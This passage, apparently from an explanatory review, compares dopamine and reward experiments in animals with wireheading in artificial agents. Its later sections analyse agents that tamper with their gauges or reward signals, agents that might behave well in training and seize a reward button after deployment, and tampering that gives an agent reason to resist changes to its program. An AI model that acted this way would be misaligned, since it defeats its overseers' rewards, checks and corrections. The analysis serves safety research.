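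The mice's dopamine neurons tracked the body's hydration, and the mice learned from it. In a further experiment, each lick of one flavoured drink sent water into the stomach, and each lick of another sent salt water. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with water, but not if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after each drinking session, when the mice had nothing left to taste and the effect on the body was still to come.

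### Is the gut signal a reward or a correction?

Researchers disagree about how to describe these internal signals. In the homeostatic model, a signal from the gut could be part of the reward r, or it could be used only to correct K̂, the brain's estimate of a flavour's effect. Either way, an animal would come to prefer sugar to sweetener.

Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, take the first view. In their account, the signals that follow swallowing are the primary reinforcer of eating, meaning that they reward the animal without any earlier learning. Flavours are secondary reinforcers, which gain their value by predicting those signals. They argue, partly from the mice that could not taste sweetness, that a delicious flavour is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep an animal interested in a food.

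The water experiment with the two keys is hard to explain on this view, and so is a similar finding about food. Mice learn to lick a flavoured liquid that brings nutrients to the stomach, but they do not learn to press a lever for the same nutrients. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit responsible in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*.

Mice need their dopamine neurons to learn which flavours bring energy. When licks of one flavour triggered glucose infusions, control mice raised their preference for it from 35% to 81%, while mice whose dopamine neurons were silenced throughout training went only from 48% to 53%. Silencing did not make mice eat less of foods whose energy content they already knew.

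Nutrients in the gut triggered dopamine release in the front part of the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain, but little or none in the striatum, the usual focus of reward research. The researchers then gave mice two calorie-free flavours and used light, instead of nutrients, to trigger dopamine release in that part of the amygdala 20 seconds after the mice licked one of them. The mice learned to prefer that flavour, but the stimulation did not make them eat more, and they would not work to receive it on its own. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens increased feeding but did not affect flavour preference.

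This looks like a pathway for correcting K̂. It marks a flavour as worth seeking, but animals do not seek the signal for itself. This is not settled, because nutrients also released dopamine in the neighbouring central amygdala, where stimulation increased eating and drinking, as Grove and colleagues would expect if dopamine there is reinforcing. It is also hard to explain by flavour learning why the rats changed sides for glucose in the portal vein, since both sides had plain water. Perhaps some internal signals act as rewards and others as corrections to K̂.

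This evidence comes mainly from rodents. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the evidence does not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

### The gut and the blood are measured too

Like taste, signals from the gut and the blood are observations, not the state itself. The brain receives them through sensors, and researchers can make those sensors give false readings.

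SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose through the gut wall, is one of the intestine's sugar sensors. A compound called MDG activates it without giving the body usable energy, much as a sweetener activates taste receptors on the tongue. Grove and colleagues found that MDG in the stomach triggered dopamine release in the amygdala, while fructose, which supplies energy but does not activate SGLT1, did not. *Learning of food preferences* reports that mice also came to prefer MDG to acesulfame K, much as they had preferred glucose.

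Sensing after absorption can distinguish glucose from MDG, a glucose analogue that the body can't metabolize, even when an earlier sensor responds to both. Zhang, Han and colleagues paired one flavour with glucose in the stomach and another with MDG in *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018). After training, mice took 92% of their licks from the glucose flavour, up from 43%. Glucose in the portal vein increased dopamine in the striatum, but MDG in the portal vein did not.

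Even the body's measurement of glucose in the blood depends on where it is taken. In the experiments of Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 5% glucose changed the rats' preference when it entered the portal vein but not when it entered a vein in the neck. Sugar in blood from the tail peaked at about 170% of its starting level in both cases, so the rest of the body was receiving about the same amount, but a sensor near the gut or liver apparently received less when the glucose entered the neck vein. Much stronger solutions in the neck vein did change the rats' preference, perhaps because enough glucose then reached the sensor.

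The dopamine neurons that track hydration respond to how concentrated the blood is. They responded much less when Grove and colleagues reduced blood volume or pressure, which can also cause thirst.

The brain has to estimate the need as well as the effect of a meal. The same team artificially activated thirst neurons in mice that had already had enough water. The mice drank eagerly, and water in the stomach then produced a larger dopamine response, as it does in a dehydrated animal. The body had no deficit, but the brain's estimate of it had changed. A more complete version of the reward formula would therefore be

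r = D(Ĥ) − D(Ĥ + K̂)

where Ĥ is the brain's estimate of the body's condition.

The internal sensors may also become less sensitive. Sung and Small argue that a regular unhealthy diet weakens nutrient signals to the brain, and that this drives overeating more than pleasure does. In one trial they cite, people of healthy weight ate a daily snack for eight weeks. The snack was either high or low in fat and sugar, but both versions had the same calories. Those given the high-fat, high-sugar snack came to like a low-fat food less, although the groups did not differ in weight gain. In another study, fat delivered straight to the stomach changed activity in the striatum in people of healthy weight but not in people with obesity, and losing 10% of their body weight did not restore the response.

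Keramati and Gutkin instead explain overeating by adding a bonus for very tasty food, whether or not the animal needs it, which makes their simulated animal settle above its set point. Sung and Small object that people in feeding trials ate more ultra-processed food without rating it as more pleasant. But the evidence for their own explanation is indirect. The snack trial measured liking, not the strength of signals from the gut, and the evidence linking the two comes largely from animals. The comparison by body weight cannot show that diet caused the difference.

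Gut and blood signals are better evidence about the body than sweetness is, because fewer things can imitate them and they arise closer to the change that matters. But they are still observations, so an animal that preferred sugar because of its gut signals would have to infer the state of its body from them.

### Preferences over tastes and preferences over states

*Active inference* is a theory of perception and action that tries to do without reward. An agent has a model of the world and a *preference distribution*, a set of probabilities for how often it would like to be in each situation. It chooses the plan whose predicted outcomes best match those preferences. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their own model by treating drive as *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that an animal of its kind would be in a given bodily condition. Drive is then low in the conditions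 that the animal's ancestors were usually in.

That version concerns states of the body, but the theory usually defines preferences over observations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that researchers testing such agents on standard learning tasks commonly treat the task's reward signal as the agent's preferred observation.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, set out the two versions side by side. For each plan a, the agent computes a cost:

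- with preferences over observations, KL[F(o | a) ‖ T(o)] + ambiguity
- with preferences over states, KL[F(s | a) ‖ T(s)] + ambiguity

F is the agent's forecast and T is its target, or preference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the forecast is from the target, and this term is called *risk*. *Ambiguity* is the average uncertainty that remains about what the agent will observe once the state is known. It is the same in both versions.

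Suppose two agents each have to choose between a weak sugar solution and a sweetener. The sugar solution nourishes and tastes sweet on 80% of sips. The sweetener never nourishes but always tastes sweet. One agent wants to taste sweetness 99% of the time, and the other wants to be nourished 99% of the time. Both know exactly what each drink does.

| | Sugar | Sweetener |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations | 0.43 | 0.01 |
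| Risk over states | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Ambiguity | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total cost, preferences over observations | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Total cost, preferences over states | 0.51 | 4.61 |

The first agent chooses the sweetener and the second chooses the sugar, although they have the same beliefs. For the second agent, sweetness matters only as evidence about whether it has eaten.

A designer might try to get the same behaviour from both by choosing preferred observations that match the preferred states. Champion and colleagues show that only some preferences over observations are consistent with the agent's model of how states produce them. In this example, an agent that wants to be nourished 99% of the time should want to taste sweetness on about 80% of sips. Wanting sweetness on 99% of sips would correspond to wanting to be nourished only 5% of the time.

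The agents disagree even with the matching preference. With a target of 80% sweetness, the observation version still chooses the sweetener, which scores 0.22 against 0.50 for the sugar (lower is better). The drinks taste so similar that the risk term differs little between them, and the sweetener's taste is more predictable.

Preferences over states, like the homeostatic model, can lead an agent to choose badly when its beliefs are wrong. Torresan and colleagues point out that minimising risk leads an agent to its goal only to the extent that its beliefs reflect the world. If the second agent wrongly believed that the sweetener was nourishing, it would assign the sweetener a cost of 0.01 and choose it over the sugar. This is the same mistake the animal makes when its K̂ is 4 and K is 0, and only later evidence, such as persistent hunger, could correct it.

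## What happens when the dopamine signal is driven directly

A sweetener gives the tongue false evidence, and the brain computes reward from that evidence in the usual way. An electrode or a flash of light can act later in this process, on the neurons that carry the reward or the prediction error. The animal then learns from a false signal even though its senses are working normally.

### Electrodes in rats and people

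The experiments behind the word "wireheading" began with a chance observation. According to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir, Olds was giving a rat brief pulses of current through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had last received one. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever.

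Olds and Milner measured how much of the time each rat spent responding on a lever that electrically stimulated its brain. According to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, spent 75–92% of the time responding while the lever delivered current and 6–21% after the current was turned off.

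Later accounts often go beyond the 1954 results. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats became addicted, "even forgetting to eat and sleep", but the 1954 figures cover only lever pressing, not what a rat would give up for the current. Later work provided that kind of evidence. In *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) describe animals that work relentlessly for current in the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract of nerve fibres, and choose it over natural rewards.

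Early researchers also assumed that the current felt good, because animals worked for it. *Seeking motivation and reward* explains that many came to doubt this because the same stimulation also makes animals explore, sniff, and work harder for other rewards. In people, raising dopamine does not reliably raise ratings of pleasure, but *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that dopamine surges from a drug track how much people want more of it.

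There are few human electrode cases. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) reports on a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. According to an extract in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at her worst she used the device all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

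None of these cases isolates dopamine, because electrical current excites whatever fibres are near the electrode. In the medial forebrain bundle, it mainly excites thick, insulated fibres that do not carry dopamine. Researchers long thought that stimulating these fibres was rewarding because the fibres excited dopamine neurons. Pallikaras and Shizgal now favour a model in which these fibres and the dopamine neurons influence behaviour by separate routes that later converge.

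### Stimulating only dopamine neurons

Optogenetics lets researchers activate only the neurons they choose. They use a virus to give those neurons a light-sensitive protein, then make them fire by shining light on them through an implanted fibre.

Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) gave eight mice a lever that triggered five seconds of dopamine neuron stimulation at 50 pulses per second (*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*). The mice were not hungry or thirsty and received no other reward, but they quickly learned to press. They pressed as much in a second hour as in the first. The homeostatic model predicts the same steady pressing for any reward that meets no need.

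When each stimulation required three or five presses, the mice pressed more and received about as many stimulations as before. When the laser stopped working, they stopped pressing almost at once, whereas animals that have been pressing for food usually stop gradually. In another test, the laser stayed on for as long as a mouse held the lever down. If the stimulation felt good from moment to moment, the mice should have learned to hold the lever down longer, but their presses got shorter. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the mice were not working for immediate pleasure, though with only four mice they could not rule out delayed pleasure or pleasure that came when the stimulation stopped.

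Monkeys also learn to prefer stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Stauffer, Lak and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, offered two monkeys a choice between unfamiliar pictures. Both led to the same amount of juice, but one also led to stimulation, and the monkeys came to prefer it after about ten trials. Light on the other side of the brain, where the neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, had no effect. In a separate test without juice, a third monkey also preferred the picture that led to stimulation.

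Animals vary in whether they will endure pain for the stimulation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction*, trained mice to poke their noses into a hole for dopamine stimulation, then added a foot shock every third time. Some mice soon cut back, but 6 of 20 in one group and 12 of 24 in another carried on.

The persistent mice were no less sensitive to pain than the others. They had taken more stimulation during training, but they would not work harder for it when there were no shocks. Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies consistently found the same lack of difference in effort. Quieting the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps animals respond to threats, raised the number of persistent mice in one group from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20, but did not change how much the mice sought stimulation without shocks.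 Persistence therefore seems to depend partly on how the brain handles the threat, not just on how strongly the dopamine signal attracts the animal.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

Prediction errors normally disappear with learning, but drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine chemically, whatever the animal expected. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that they therefore add an error, D, that no prediction can cancel. Leaving out a detail of the discounting, the error on moving from state s to the drug state s′ is

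δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The "max" keeps the error from falling below D, however much the animal already expects. Without it, the value of taking the drug would rise to r + D and the error would then fall to zero, as if the drug were a slightly larger ordinary reward.

One of Redish's simulations uses r = 1 and D = 0.025. Suppose nothing of value follows the drug, and each experience moves the value by a tenth of the prediction error. The value of an ordinary reward of 1 levels off at 1. The value of the drug passes 1 after about 35 doses and then grows by 0.0025 with each dose. It reaches 2 about 400 doses after passing 1, and 3.5 about 1,000 doses after passing 1. The simulated agent increasingly chooses the drug over larger rewards, and a fixed price deters it less and less.

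Redish thought it very unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit, since the body adapts to drugs. In a version of the model where each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%, values stayed finite and the agent behaved much the same.

The model predicts that an experienced animal's dopamine will rise twice, at the cue for the drug and again at the drug itself. With an ordinary reward that the animal fully expects, dopamine rises only at the cue. Measurements in rats trained with cocaine showed both rises, but *Disordered gambling*, a review, describes the tests in humans as more equivocal.

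A stricter test uses *blocking*. If a bell already predicts food and a light then comes on with the bell, an animal learns little about the light, because the expected food produces no prediction error. Under the model, a drug should always produce an error of at least D, so the animal should learn about the light as well. *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this with cocaine and found blocking, which contradicts the model. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) found no blocking in animals that responded strongly to nicotine, so the prediction may hold for some individuals and drugs.

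The formula also implies that an animal can never learn that a dose is worth less than expected, because the error is never negative. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, found that rats could learn this. According to *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, models of this kind also predict that animals will ignore a drug's harmful consequences from the start, but animals usually do so only after long use.

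It is still plausible that drugs add to the teaching signal, but the experiments are evidence against the stronger claim that learning can never compensate for it.

### Stimulation that teaches and stimulation that pays

Researchers have more control over the size and timing of a false dopamine signal with light than with a drug. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) compared one-second bursts at 20 pulses per second, roughly the rate of a natural prediction error, with bursts at 50, well above that rate.

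Rats pressed a lever for bursts of either 20 or 50 pulses when every press delivered one. When a burst took five or ten presses on average, the rats in the 20-pulse group largely stopped pressing for it, although they kept pressing for sugar pellets. The rats in the 50-pulse group kept pressing for both bursts and pellets. The researchers then disconnected the levers and played sounds that had previously come before each outcome. The sound for pellets increased pressing on the pellet lever, and the sound for the 50-pulse burst increased pressing on the stimulation lever. The sound for the 20-pulse burst did not significantly increase pressing on either lever.

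A blocking experiment showed that the weaker bursts could still produce learning. Rats first learned that a light predicted a particular food, and the researchers then added a sound to the light. The rats would normally have ignored the sound, but a 20-pulse burst as the food arrived made them learn about it. When the researchers later gave the rats an aversion to that food, they responded less to the sound. The burst had therefore led them to associate the sound with that specific food, not just made the sound attractive.

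Pulse rate may not be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also stimulated mice at 20 pulses per second, yet the mice poked three times for each burst, and some endured shocks to get it. Each burst lasted three seconds, which may be long enough to turn a teaching signal into something an animal seeks. Millard and colleagues' two groups were also small, with six rats in one and five in the other.

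### Changing the signal without changing the belief

When a mouse finds water at a port, it learns something about the port and its dopamine rises, so either the information or the dopamine might change its next choice. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton separated these two possible causes in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*.

The task had two steps. A mouse chose left or right, which opened either a top or a bottom port, where it might find water. Left usually opened one port and right the other, but on 20% of trials the choice opened the opposite port from usual. The chance of water was either 80% at one port and 20% at the other, or 50% at both, and these chances changed from time to time without warning.

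Suppose left usually leads to the top port. A mouse goes right, reaches the top port through a rare transition, and finds water. A mouse that understands the task will go left next, because left is more likely to lead to the top port. If reward only strengthened the last choice, the mouse would go right again. The 18 mice tended to switch after a reward that followed a rare transition and to repeat their choice after one that followed a usual transition.

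As in the two-port task of Qü and colleagues, these choices did not show whether the mice stored a separate value for each port or inferred which port was currently better. Ignoring the periods when the ports are equal, suppose a mouse that infers the better port starts with even odds and finds water at the top port. Its belief that the top port is better rises to 0.8, so its estimate of the chance of water at the bottom port falls from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A mouse that stores separate values would still estimate 0.5 for the bottom port.

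The dopamine recordings favoured inference. If one port had just given water and the mouse reached the other on the next trial, the dopamine response to the tone announcing the second port was smaller. In the nucleus accumbens, a higher predicted value also increased the dopamine response to the announcement and reduced the response to the outcome, as expected of a prediction error.

The researchers then stimulated dopamine neurons in seven other mice with five light pulses at 25 per second. In a separate setting where poking a port delivered the same pulses, these mice poked it significantly more than control mice did, so the pulses were strong enough to reinforce an action. In the two-step task, the pulses came on a quarter of the trials, either just after the left–right choice or at the tone that announced the outcome.

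Stimulation just after the choice made a mouse more likely to repeat it. Stimulation at the outcome had no detectable effect on the next choice, although dopamine normally changes most at that moment. The researchers calculated that the data were about 21 times more likely if these pulses had no effect on that choice than if they acted like a reward. The pulses did make the mice start the next trial sooner.

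Silencing the dopamine neurons at the outcome didn't change the mice's later choices either, even though the same silencing discouraged actions in another task. Real rewards kept guiding the mice when the dopamine that normally accompanies them was suppressed, which makes it harder to argue that the artificial pulses were too weak to imitate a reward.

### A network that infers in one part and learns values in another

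The researchers built a neural network with two parts to explain how this could happen. One part represents the prefrontal cortex. It receives the current observation and the last action, and learns to predict the next observation. Predicting well requires tracking the hidden state, because that state affects where water appears. The other part represents the basal ganglia, a group of structures that receive much of the brain's dopamine. It receives the cortical activity and uses prediction errors to learn values and actions.

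After training, the researchers froze every connection in the network. Its choices still changed from trial to trial, because each reward changed the activity circulating in the cortical part, and the basal ganglia part responded to the new activity with an action it had learned during training.

To simulate stimulation, the researchers adjusted the connections in the basal ganglia part of the network as a positive prediction error would. This strengthens the action the network has just taken in its present situation. Stimulation just after the network chooses left makes it more likely to choose left next time. At the outcome, the network has just poked the top or bottom port, so stimulation strengthens that action and does not affect the choice between left and right. Over 12 runs, simulated stimulation affected left-right choices when it came just after the choice but not when it came at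 the outcome, as in the mice.

However, the mice never treated water and its absence the same way. After finding no water, they were about equally likely to repeat their choice whether the transition had been usual or rare. The network reproduced this only after the researchers changed its cortical input so that it represented an unrewarded outcome the same way at either port. The model was therefore partly fitted to the data, and other models might fit them too.

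The mice also had weeks of training before the stimulation began, so the result concerns how skilled animals use rewards from one trial to the next. In the model, the basal ganglia part still first learns what to do in each situation from prediction errors.

The water-tank agent also shows that a false dopamine signal can train behaviour without creating a false belief. Suppose someone adds 0.5 to the agent's prediction error every time the agent switches on a lamp beside the tank. The agent learns to switch on the lamp, but it still judges the water level correctly because it computes its belief about the water from the gauge and its own actions, without using the prediction error.

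Whether false reward prediction errors can eventually distort an agent's beliefs depends on how the agent learned to form them. In the networks that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built, the cortical part learns by predicting observations, so these false errors never reach its connections. The networks that Hennig and colleagues built learned to track hidden states entirely through errors in predicting reward, so months of false errors could change what such a network tracks.

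### Where stimulation enters the chain

The world shapes an animal's habits in stages. Its senses inform its beliefs, its beliefs feed into reward, and reward feeds into the prediction error that trains its values and actions. Interfering at different stages has different effects.

| Stage | Interference in animals | Interference with the tank agent | Does the agent misjudge the water? |
|---|---|---|---|
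| Senses | A sweetener on the tongue | Taping the word "full" over the gauge | Yes, if it trusts the gauge |
| Inferred state | Activating thirst neurons in a mouse that has drunk enough | Overwriting its stored probability of "full" | Yes |
| Reward | Dopamine bursts at 50 pulses per second, probably | Sending a 1 down the reward line | Only if it treats reward as evidence about the water |
| Prediction error | Brief dopamine pulses near the natural rate | Adding 0.5 to the error | Not directly |

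The last two rows are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Reward and an added error are both added in the formula for δ, so a learner that only adjusts its values will respond to an extra 0.5 in the same way whatever its source. Mice that press a lever for stimulation could be seeking a reward or repeating an action that a false error has strengthened. Millard and colleagues' test with sounds helps because it shows whether the animal expects the stimulation as a particular outcome. Rats expected it at 50 pulses per second but apparently not at 20.

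### Which kind of tampering it is

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the 1954 rats with an agent that has a delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. For reinforcement learners, he calls the box "a precise analogy" to the original experiment. The agent raises its observed reward by using the box, just as the rat raises its reward by pressing a bar.

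Everitt and colleagues list the rats under reward-function tampering, alongside an agent that rewrites the program computing its reward, but they treat the delusion box as input tampering.

Hibbard's comparison holds for the agent he has in mind, whose reward is one of its observations. Anything that rewrites the observations can also rewrite the reward, and the agent has no separate reward function to interfere with. But the comparison leaves out the effect on the agent's picture of the world. An agent inside a delusion box no longer receives accurate information about its surroundings, whereas a rat with an electrode can still see the lever and the cage. The mice in the two-step task also kept drawing sensible conclusions from water while the laser drove their dopamine neurons.

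Everitt and colleagues' classification therefore fits brain stimulation better, since stimulation acts on the output of the reward mechanism and leaves the inputs alone. But the classification was not designed for brief pulses near the natural rate. It describes agents that maximise the reward they observe, and does not separately include the error that trains them. Changing only that error alters neither the rule that computes reward nor the reward value it produces.

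The classification affects Hibbard's larger argument. He reasons that if the delusion box is the right way to extend wireheading to agents without reward signals, then agents that compute utility from a model of the world can avoid wireheading, because they have no reason to use the box. The electrode is a different threat, because an agent with good reasons to keep its senses accurate can still be retrained by any person or accident that alters its prediction errors.

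## Why a reward read from observations favours corrupting them

A rat with an electrode learns what the lever does by pressing it. An agent with a predictive model can foresee that tampering would raise its reward, and compare that reward with the one it would get by doing its job. The tank agent can do this when a program reads the gauge and gives a reward of 1 for "full".

### Pumping or taping

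Suppose the tank is empty and the agent knows it. Pumping fills the tank with probability 0.8, and the gauge then reads "full" with probability 0.9. If the pump fails, the gauge still reads "full" with probability 0.1. After the penalty of 0.2 for pumping, the agent can expect

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.54

Taping the word "full" over the gauge earns 1 for certain, minus a penalty of 0.05, which comes to 0.95.

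| Action | Chance of a "full" reading | Penalty | Expected total | Chance the tank is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Pump | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| Tape | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Pump and tape | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The agent is not mistaken about anything when it tapes over the gauge. It correctly predicts that the tank will stay empty and that the reading will be false, but it is rewarded only for the reading. Once the tape is up, pumping subtracts 0.2 from its reward and adds nothing.

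The agent would still tape over the gauge if it had better equipment. Pumping would be worth 0.6 with a perfect gauge, and 0.8 if the pump also never failed. The agent would even tape over the gauge of a tank it knew to be full, because an uncovered gauge misreads a full tank 10% of the time. Leaving the gauge alone is then worth 0.9, less than the 0.95 for taping over it.

Taping can be the better choice even when the agent isn't sure that the tape will work. If a failed attempt leaves the gauge measuring an empty tank, the agent only has to think that taping has more than about a 54% chance of success. If the tape is certain to work, pumping is better only when the penalty for taping is more than 0.46.

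### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would tamper in this way if they had a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent, runs a program on each observation from the world, and passes the result to the agent. The agent chooses the program as part of each action, and the rest of the action affects the world as usual. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. The outside world has no access to the program and so cannot respond to it.

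The thought experiment uses idealised agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau compare four such agents, which differ mainly in what gives them utility.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as a number within each observation. It can program the box to replace that number with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. The higher its usual reward, the surer it must be that the box exists before it uses it. If it usually earns r̄ per step, it will use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). That threshold is 0.67 for an agent that usually earns 0.5 and 0.91 for one that usually earns 0.9. The agent may use the box at lower probabilities too, because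 the calculation assumes that if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing and behaving normally earns the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent gets no reward signal. It gains utility once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal in the world would take ten steps, but a series of three observations would be enough to indicate success. The agent can have the box produce those three observations, and it will do so if it thinks the probability that a box exists is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. An agent without a reward signal therefore still has an incentive to tamper with its observations if it judges its success by them.

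The prediction-seeking agent gains utility each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated and would cause it to make mistakes, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out possible environments, and it does not consistently use the box. Suppose eight equally likely environments fit everything it has seen, and all eight include a box. Real observations could reduce the eight to four, then two, then one. An observation that the agent wrote for itself would be the same in all eight environments, so it would rule out none of them. The agent would therefore gain no utility while the box blocked its real observations.

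Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but this does not follow from its resistance to the box. The agent leaves the gauge alone because its goal is to learn from it. Keeping the tank full is not part of that goal, so the agent would pump water only if doing so taught it something.

The support for these conclusions is also partly informal. Ring and Orseau present "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

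The results for the other agents are easier to accept, since each one's utility depends on a number or pattern that the box can produce. The goal-seeker's utility depends only on its observations. Ring and Orseau do not consider an agent whose goal concerns the state of the world, so the results do not show that every agent with a goal would use the box.

### Dewey and the reward button

A designer might respond by no longer basing the reward on the gauge. The owner of the tank could instead lift the lid each evening and, if there is water inside, press a button that gives a reward of 1. Taping over the gauge would then earn nothing.

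Daniel Dewey's argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011) also applies to this design. Dewey argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people have other goals, a very intelligent agent of this kind would often work against them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, illustrates the argument with a reward button. The programmers press the button when the agent does something they like, hoping the agent will work out what they want. But taking control of the button would earn more reward than pleasing the programmers. In the tank example, pumping is now worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the agent can press the button itself, doing so is worth 1 minus a deduction for reaching the button, so it is the better choice whenever that deduction is below 0.4.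 The owner measures the water perfectly, but the agent can still interfere with the signal that carries the result.

The programmers could build the button into the agent as a sealed box that issues rewards, and make the box intelligent enough to punish attempts to modify it. *Embedded Agency* argues that an agent that understood its situation would still be motivated to take control of the box. The agent might behave well throughout training and try to take control only after deployment.

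Dewey's argument concerns an agent that predicts how much reward it will receive. An agent could instead judge predicted outcomes with its current utility function. It would then have no reason to take over the button unless that function rated a future of holding the button down highly. *Embedded Agency* reports that the wireheading problem vanishes with this change. That is true for the button, but Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker uses the delusion box even though it judges its future with a fixed function, because that function takes observations as its input.

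*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a practical reason why designers keep using reward signals. Somebody has to write a utility function over states by hand, such as 1 for a won chess position and −1 for a lost one. Dewey instead proposed agents that learn the utility function from evidence.

### A proof that tampering wins

Africa and Ting state conditions under which tampering is always the best choice. In their model, reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the observation. They call an action task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the state of the world, as pumping does. They then make three assumptions:

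- Manipulation: there is a tampering action that gives an expected reward of 1 in every state.
- Task limit: no task-focused action gives an expected reward above some number r_task, which is less than 1.
- Availability: the agent can take the tampering action in every state.

The proof compares tampering now with doing the task now. An agent that tampers at every step receives 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because 1 is the largest reward available at any step. An agent that starts with a task-focused action receives at most r_task for it, and at most γ/(1 − γ) from all later steps. Tampering is therefore better by at least

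1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task

which is greater than zero.

For the tank, r_task is 0.9 because the gauge reads "full" at most 90% of the time if the agent leaves it alone. Ignoring the penalties, taping the gauge beats any honest action by at least 0.1. This result does not depend on the discount factor, so making the agent more patient does not help.

The lemma implies that a policy which maximises the reward will use the tampering action, but not that an agent will discover it. Its assumptions are also strong, and real tampering can violate each of them.

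### When the assumptions fail

If tampering reduces the reward by c each time, the manipulation assumption fails, because the agent no longer gets the full reward of 1. The same proof still works as long as 1 − c is more than any task-focused action can earn. For example, if taping over the gauge every day reduces the reward by 0.05, the agent still earns 0.95 a day, which is more than the 0.9 it could earn at most from task-focused actions.

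Availability fails if the agent can tamper only in certain places or for a limited time. For example, the owner may eventually notice the tape and disconnect the agent, which then earns nothing more. If we ignore the penalties, set γ to 0.9 per day, and assume the agent could otherwise keep the tank full and earn 0.9 a day, then leaving the gauge alone is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. Taping it for n days is worth 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is more than 9 only if n is at least 22. The agent therefore does better to tamper only if it expects to hide the tape for more than three weeks.

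Tampering can also hide information that an agent would otherwise need. Under the lemma's assumptions, this doesn't reduce its reward, because an agent that can collect the maximum reward in every state doesn't need to know which state it is in. Ignorance matters only if it can lead to a state where tampering stops working or is no longer possible, in which case either the manipulation or the availability assumption fails. For example, if the water in the tank also cooled the agent's circuits, an agent that had taped over the gauge might not notice the tank running dry until it overheated.

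In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau consider an environment that can alter the agent's program. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their real observations to get utility from the box, so they cannot see threats coming while using it. The goal-seeker might first hide or eliminate threats, then use the box. It might also pursue its goal in the world instead.

The reinforcement-learning agent avoids this conflict because it can falsify the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. In the simple case that Ring and Orseau analyse, it then receives the maximum reward for as long as its program stays unchanged, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. Being able to tamper therefore gives the agent a reason to resist changes to its program.

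Finally, the task limit does not hold if the agent can earn the full reward without tampering. If the gauge were perfect and the tank already full, the agent would earn the full reward of 1 by doing nothing, and tampering could not increase it.

### Language models that grade themselves

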